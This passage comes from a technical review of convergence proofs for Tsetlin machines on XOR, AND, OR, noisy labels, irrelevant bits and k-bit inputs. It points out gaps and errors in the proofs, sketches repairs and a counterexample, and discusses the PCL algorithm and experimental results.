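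The proof of Theorem 2 has a larger gap. The paper acknowledges that clauses holding the first pattern can drift away from it while others learn the second, which turns the first pattern's feedback back on. It states that the machine has converged once each pattern has T clauses, but doesn't show that the machine ever reaches that state.

A run of one positive sample isn't always enough here, because a clause starts to vote as soon as it is empty. If that is the Tth vote, Type I feedback stops and the clause stays empty. With T = 1 this always happens. The path in the table above avoids the problem by letting Type II feedback add both correct literals before Type I removes the last wrong one. The same idea works for any depth and any T ≤ m/2:

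1. Let only negative samples arrive. Type II feedback adds literals to every clause that outputs 1 on them, until none does. Every clause is now ¬x₁ ∧ x₂, x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ or a contradiction.
2. Suppose (0, 1) has fewer than T votes. Since m is at least 2T, there must be either a contradiction or more than T copies of x₁ ∧ ¬x₂. Pick a contradiction or a surplus copy to convert.
3. Let (0, 1) samples strip wrong literals from the chosen clause, and let negative samples add literals to it. If a wrong literal comes back before a missing correct one arrives, strip it again. The correct one moves a step closer to include each time, so it eventually gets in. Then remove any wrong literals that remain.
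4. Repeat until both patterns have T clauses.

The other clauses can stay unchanged throughout. They output 0 on negative samples, so Type II feedback doesn't affect them, and each has at least an even chance of receiving no feedback when a positive sample arrives. The path therefore has a probability above zero from every starting state, and Theorem 2 is correct for every finite s above 1. The five lemmas alone don't prove the theorem, and the argument doesn't establish how long training takes.

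### The spare clauses

When T is below m/2, each pattern can have its T clauses with m − 2T clauses left over. Jiao and colleagues warned that m and T "need to be carefully chosen" because the leftover clauses might learn the same wrong pattern. For example, with six clauses and T = 2, two leftover clauses of the form x₁ ∧ x₂ would give (1, 1) two votes, enough for a false positive at a threshold of T.

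Zhang and colleagues resolved this in 2026 by looking at Type II feedback after Type I has stopped. They write that the XOR study had "omitted" Type II feedback, which is a little unfair. The study's case tables include it, but the study didn't work out what Type II does at this stage. In the example, u₂ = 1 for the sample (1, 1), so the machine keeps changing as each copy pushes ¬x₁ and ¬x₂ into the two spare clauses until they output 0.

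The machine is therefore at rest when every positive sample has at least T votes and no clause outputs 1 on a sample labelled 0. With two input bits, the second condition rules out the empty clause, every clause with a single literal, x₁ ∧ x₂ and ¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, leaving only the two correct clauses and contradictions. A spare clause must then either duplicate a correct pattern or never vote, so a machine at rest classifies all four inputs correctly at a threshold of T. If training stops earlier, a spare clause can still be wrong.

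Zhang and colleagues oversimplify how a partial clause becomes complete. They describe the clause x₁ gaining ¬x₂ from (1, 1) samples and becoming x₁ ∧ ¬x₂. But the same samples also push ¬x₁ towards inclusion, so the clause may become a contradiction, and with two-state automata it always does. If (1, 0) then has fewer than T votes, Type I feedback can remove ¬x₁ and complete the pattern. Otherwise the contradiction can remain as a harmless spare clause.

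## AND, OR, noise and longer inputs: the later proofs

The 2021 preprint *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the AND and the OR* covers the two remaining two-bit operators on clean data. Zhang and colleagues presented a much longer version in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. That version also covers wrong labels, irrelevant variables and inputs of any length k. In the acknowledgments, they credit one reviewer with prompting the work on noise and another with suggesting that they extend the proofs from two bits to k.

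### AND needs one clause

AND is 1 only on (1, 1), so the single clause x₁ ∧ x₂ represents it. The theorem is that any clause converges almost surely to x₁ ∧ x₂ as long as both types of feedback stay switched on. In practice this means setting T above the number of clauses, so the vote total never reaches T.

Zhang and colleagues use a frozen-automata analysis. They fix the two automata for x₁ in each of their four arrangements and work out how each x₂ automaton moves for every sample and every action of its partner. Across the resulting 128 cases, all four automata reinforce each other in only one combination of actions. The proof doesn't show a path to that state, but a run of (1, 1) samples leads to it, as it did for a single XOR pattern. The theorem therefore holds at every depth and every finite s above 1.

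With a lower T, training can stop before every clause has learned the pattern. In a test with seven clauses, T = 5, s = 4 and N = 50, five clauses learned AND within a few epochs (passes over the training data) and the updates stopped. The other two clauses must have been contradictions, because any two-bit clause other than AND or a contradiction outputs 1 on some negative sample.

### OR lets clauses share patterns

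OR has three positive inputs, and training samples of one can gradually undo a clause that has learned another. As with XOR, the machine can stop changing only when the threshold T has switched off Type I feedback. Every positive input then has at least T votes, and no clause outputs 1 on (0, 0).

Unlike in XOR, one clause can cover two positive inputs, because x₁ accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1) and still rejects (0, 0). With two clauses and T = 1, this allows several different resting points, including these two:

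| Input | Label | Votes from x₁ and x₂ | Votes from x₁ and ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, each positive input gets its one vote, so Type I feedback is off. The input (0, 0) gets no votes, so Type II feedback has nothing to correct.

The theorem requires T ≤ ⌊m/2⌋, where m is the number of clauses, so 2T clauses are enough to cover the three patterns. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have no literal in common, so each needs its own T clauses. Those clauses can also provide the votes for (1, 1).

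The lemma that describes the resting points has a small error. It rules out clauses made only of negated literals but not the empty clause. Read literally, it would count the usual starting configuration as a resting point, since an empty clause votes for every input. The k-bit version of the lemma fixes this by ruling out any clause that outputs 1 on a negative sample.

The proof again assumes that Type I feedback will eventually be blocked. The path that works for XOR also works here, with one extra step. Once (1, 0) and (0, 1) have T votes each, (1, 1) may still have too few because some clauses are x₁ ∧ ¬x₂. Samples of (1, 1) can remove the ¬x₂, which adds a vote for (1, 1) without taking votes from other inputs. So this theorem is also correct for every finite s above 1.

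In a test with seven clauses and T = 3, the updates stopped with the clauses x₁ (twice), x₂ (twice), x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, x₁ ∧ x₂ and ¬x₁ ∧ x₂. Zhang and colleagues report 3, 4 and 5 votes for the three patterns, but these clauses give 3, 3 and 5. All are at least T, so the conclusion still holds. With T = 4, the updates never stopped. Each pattern had at least two clauses in the run they show, but in other runs a pattern occasionally had only one.

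### Wrong labels remove every resting point

The next theorem states that AND, OR and XOR have no absorbing state when some labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues work through the types of wrong label for AND and extend the reasoning to the other two operators. A shorter argument covers any number of bits and any T. Suppose an input sometimes arrives with label 1 and sometimes with label 0. In an absorbing state, no clause can output 1 on this input, because the copies with label 0 would add literals to that clause. But then the input gets no votes, so the copies with label 1 trigger Type I feedback, which weakens the literals of clauses that output 0.

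This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' result for one bit with noise, which concerns long-run shares of time rather than absorption. No such result exists yet for two bits.

A proof for two bits would have to account for how T limits the depth that included literals can reach, as well as for deeper automata. With T = 1, as in the XOR run with 100 states per action, literals that become included from the usual start stay in the first include state however large N is.

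For now the evidence that the machine copes with wrong labels comes from experiments:

| Task | Clauses, T, s, N | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AND, 5% of positive samples mislabelled | 7, 4, 3, 100 | Updates continued; at least two clauses held AND in most runs |
| OR, 10% of positive samples mislabelled | 7, 4, 3, 100 | Updates continued; at least two clauses covered each pattern |
| AND, with (0, 1) labelled 1 in 90% of cases | 7, 3, 3, 100 | Three clauses accepted (0, 1) and three accepted (1, 1) |
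| XOR, 40% of labels wrong, 10 irrelevant bits | 20, 15, 3.9, 100 | Learned XOR in 99% of 200 runs |
| XOR, 10% label noise, 18 irrelevant bits | 20, 10, 3, 128 | 100% accuracy from 5,000 samples |

The OR test doesn't isolate the effect of noise, because with seven clauses and T = 4, OR has no resting point and the updates would have continued even on clean data. In the third test, the machine learned what the labels described, because an input labelled 1 nine times out of ten is a positive pattern in the data.

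The fourth test is the most impressive, but it would fall outside the convergence theorems' conditions even without label noise. Half of its 20 clauses vote against the class, so an input can get at most ten votes, short of T = 15, and Type I feedback never switches off. Zhang and colleagues also cite a result by Svein Anders Tunheim and colleagues for a convolutional Tsetlin machine, which scans an image in patches. It reached 99.99% mean test accuracy on 4 × 4 binary images with 4 informative and 12 irrelevant bits, after training on 2,500 samples with 40% of the labels flipped.

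### Irrelevant variables make T necessary

Now suppose the labels are correct but each input has an extra random bit x₃ that doesn't affect them. If Type I feedback is always on, the machine never settles on a clause, even for AND. Positive samples with x₃ = 1 push x₃ into the clause x₁ ∧ x₂, and those with x₃ = 0 then push it out again.

With a suitable T, the machine has stable states, in which it stops changing. In these states, each positive input gets T votes whether x₃ is 0 or 1, and no clause accepts a negative input. The theorems state that the machine converges almost surely when T ≤ m for AND and when T ≤ ⌊m/2⌋ for OR and XOR, with any number of irrelevant bits. The proofs again identify these stable states but don't show a path to them. The earlier repair steps also work here, since a clause that misses a positive sample only because of its x₃ literal can drop that literal and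 keep the others.

The machine can keep the irrelevant bit in its clauses and still classify correctly. In a test of AND with five clauses, T = 2, s = 3 and N = 100, it settled on two copies of x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ and two of x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃. Every (1, 1) input gets two votes whether x₃ is 0 or 1, but someone reading a single clause would conclude that x₃ matters. With one clause and T = 1, the machine settled on x₁ ∧ x₂. It also settled in tests of OR and XOR with one irrelevant bit, using T = 2 and five and seven clauses respectively.

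Zhang and colleagues report that convergence becomes difficult when T is above m/2, because the machine then needs T clauses without x₃. The requirement is slightly weaker, at least 2T − m clauses with neither x₃ nor ¬x₃, because clauses that include one of these literals can supply some of the votes. With five clauses and T = 4, the machine needs at least three clauses with neither literal. These are hard to maintain because Type I feedback keeps adding x₃ or ¬x₃ to them until every positive input has T votes.

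The theorems also assume that every combination of input bits keeps recurring. Two useful bits and 18 irrelevant ones have 1,048,576 possible combinations, far more than the 5,000 samples in the XOR test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training sets of polynomial size are enough, but say they have not proved it.

### From two bits to k

The number of literal-by-literal cases grows too quickly for this method to work on long inputs. For functions with a single positive input, Zhang and colleagues instead sort clauses into three classes. With three bits and the pattern (1, 0, 1), the classes look like this:

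| Class | Examples | Why it rests or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃ | Type I feedback reinforces every action, and Type II has no false match to correct |
| Partial match | x₁ ∧ x₃; the empty clause | It accepts the pattern, so Type I draws in the missing literals |
| Non-match | x₂; x₁ ∧ x₂ | It rejects the pattern, so Type I pushes its literals out |

Only the exact match is absorbing while both types of feedback stay on. A sequence of positive samples again leads to it from every other state, so the theorem holds for any k. In a five-bit test with the pattern (1, 0, 1, 0, 1), three clauses and T = 5, every run converged.

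But longer inputs can make the wait very long. A contradiction changes only on positive samples. If all inputs are equally common, k = 20, s = 3 and no clause votes for the pattern, a given literal in a contradiction takes about 6.3 million samples on average to move one step towards exclude.

For functions with several positive inputs, the theorem guarantees almost sure convergence when T ≤ ⌊m/e⌋. Here e is the number of "clusters", groups of positive inputs that share a 1 in at least one position. In OR, (1, 0) and (1, 1) share a 1 in x₁, and (0, 1) and (1, 1) share one in x₂, so e = 2. The proof assigns T clauses to each cluster and assumes that one clause can represent every input in it.

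That assumption fails, for example, for x₁ ∧ (x₂ XOR x₃), whose positive inputs are 110 and 101. They share a 1 in x₁, so e = 1, and the theorem allows T = 2 with two clauses. Each positive input then needs votes from both clauses. But x₁ is the only literal true of both inputs, so each clause must be either x₁ or empty. Both of these options also accept 100 and 111, which have label 0, so Type II feedback keeps changing the clauses and no resting point exists. The same happens with one clause and T = 1.

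This counterexample comes from an independent check, not from the paper. No other condition in the proof rules it out. The lemma behind the theorem correctly requires T votes for every positive input and no false positives, but these requirements conflict here. The corresponding theorem for several patterns with irrelevant bits uses the same bound and has the same problem.

The definition can also count too many clusters. NAND outputs 1 on 00, 01 and 10. No two of these inputs share a 1, so e = 3, but two clauses, ¬x₁ and ¬x₂, cover all three. NAND is OR with both inputs flipped, and the machine treats a bit and its negation alike, so the bound should be the same for NAND and OR.

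A better definition of e would be the smallest number of clauses that together accept every positive input and no negative one. T copies of each of these clauses would then form a resting point whenever T ≤ ⌊m/e⌋. For x₁ ∧ (x₂ XOR x₃), e would be 2, and T = 1 would work with two clauses. This repairs the argument that a resting point exists, but a complete proof would also need to show that one can be reached from every starting configuration, which the paper doesn't show for general functions of k bits.

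The experiments could not have exposed the problem. The noise-free test with two patterns used (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0, 0), and a single clause, x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ ¬x₄, accepts exactly those two inputs. With five clauses and T = 2, the machine could also have used a separate clause for each pattern. Three tests on eight-bit inputs with irrelevant bits also converged every time. One used a single pattern fixed by the first four bits. The other two added a second pattern, fixed by the last four bits in one test and the last three in the other.

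### A simpler algorithm for conjunctions

Before the k-bit theorems appeared, a partly overlapping team tried to prove convergence for more than two bits by changing the algorithm. In *Generalized Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines* (2023), Belaid, Sharma and colleagues introduced Probabilistic Concept Learning (PCL). They retitled the paper more cautiously for its 2025 publication at AAAI, an AI conference, as *Generalized Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Automaton Based Algorithms*. This version states that the proof does not imply convergence of the original Tsetlin machine.

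In PCL, each automaton's feedback depends only on the sample's label and the value of its own literal. It no longer depends on the clause's output or, therefore, on the other literals. PCL has no inaction, voting target or parameter s. Instead, each clause has its own inclusion probability p, and PCL outputs 1 if any clause does.

On a positive sample, a literal of value 1 moves towards include with probability p and otherwise towards exclude, while a literal of value 0 always moves towards exclude. On a negative sample, a literal of value 0 moves towards include with probability p and otherwise towards exclude, while a literal of value 1 moves towards exclude with probability p and otherwise towards include.

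The theorem concerns a single clause trained on every possible input equally often. If the target is a conjunction of r literals, a share β = 2⁻ʳ of the inputs is positive. The formulas in the proof then simplify to these chances of a step towards include:

| Literal | Chance per sample |
|---|---|
| In the target | 1/2 + β(2p − 1) |
| Negation of a literal in the target | 1/2 − βp |
| Irrelevant | 1/2 − β(1 − p)/2 |

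The target's literals drift towards include only if p > 0.5, and irrelevant ones drift towards exclude only if p < 1. This gives the condition 0.5 < p < 1.

Belaid and colleagues conclude that PCL converges almost surely, but at finite depth the automata keep switching, as in the noisy one-bit case. The drift also halves with each literal added to the target. With p = 0.75 and N = 100, an irrelevant literal is included in about four of every million samples if the target has two literals, but in about 49% of samples if it has ten.

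Their experiments also show how the standard machine copes with longer inputs. They gave single-clause versions of both algorithms 100 epochs to learn randomly chosen conjunctions:

| Training data | Algorithm | Success, 4 bits | Success, 12 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole truth table each epoch | Tsetlin machine, s = 1.0 | 100% | 29.5% |
| Whole truth table each epoch | PCL, p = 0.95 | 95.1% | 34.2% |
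| One positive and one negative sample each epoch | Tsetlin machine, s = 1.1 | 100% | 96.9% |
| One positive and one negative sample each epoch | PCL, p = 0.7 | 98% | 90.7% |

At 12 bits, balancing the classes mattered far more than the choice of algorithm, even though the balanced runs used only 200 samples in all. In the full truth table, a conjunction of many literals has very few positive samples. On a two-class version of the Iris flower dataset, PCL reached 92.4% accuracy and the standard machine reached 95.0%. Belaid and colleagues say that PCL cannot yet compete with the best classifiers.

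### The 2026 claims and outside assessment

Zhang and colleagues make a much broader claim for their own k-bit results. They call the theory "the first principled explanation" of the mechanism that governs the Tsetlin machine in practical settings, because practical machines convert all data to bits. They also say it broadly explains the performance patterns of earlier empirical studies.

The resting-point conditions explain how T divides clauses among patterns and why irrelevant literals can survive in a correct machine. They explain much less about performance on real data, which usually contain some wrong labels. For such data, the paper proves only that training never comes to rest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which would show that the machine usually learns a rule with few errors from a limited number of samples.

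Zhang and colleagues also note that other methods already learn conjunctions and disjunctions. They warn that a clause can become harder to interpret when it covers several patterns, or when a machine with many clauses accumulates irrelevant literals. They suggest limiting the length or number of clauses where transparency is essential.

Searches up to December 2026 found no analysis of the proofs from outside the group. They also didn't turn up the ICLR reviews of the paper by Zhang, Jiao and Granmo, which ICLR's poster page lists as *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines for Basic Boolean Operators*. That page shows the abstract but no reviews. The PCL paper doesn't count as an outside check, because although Belaid works at NILU, a Norwegian climate and environmental research institute, Jiao and Granmo are co-authors.
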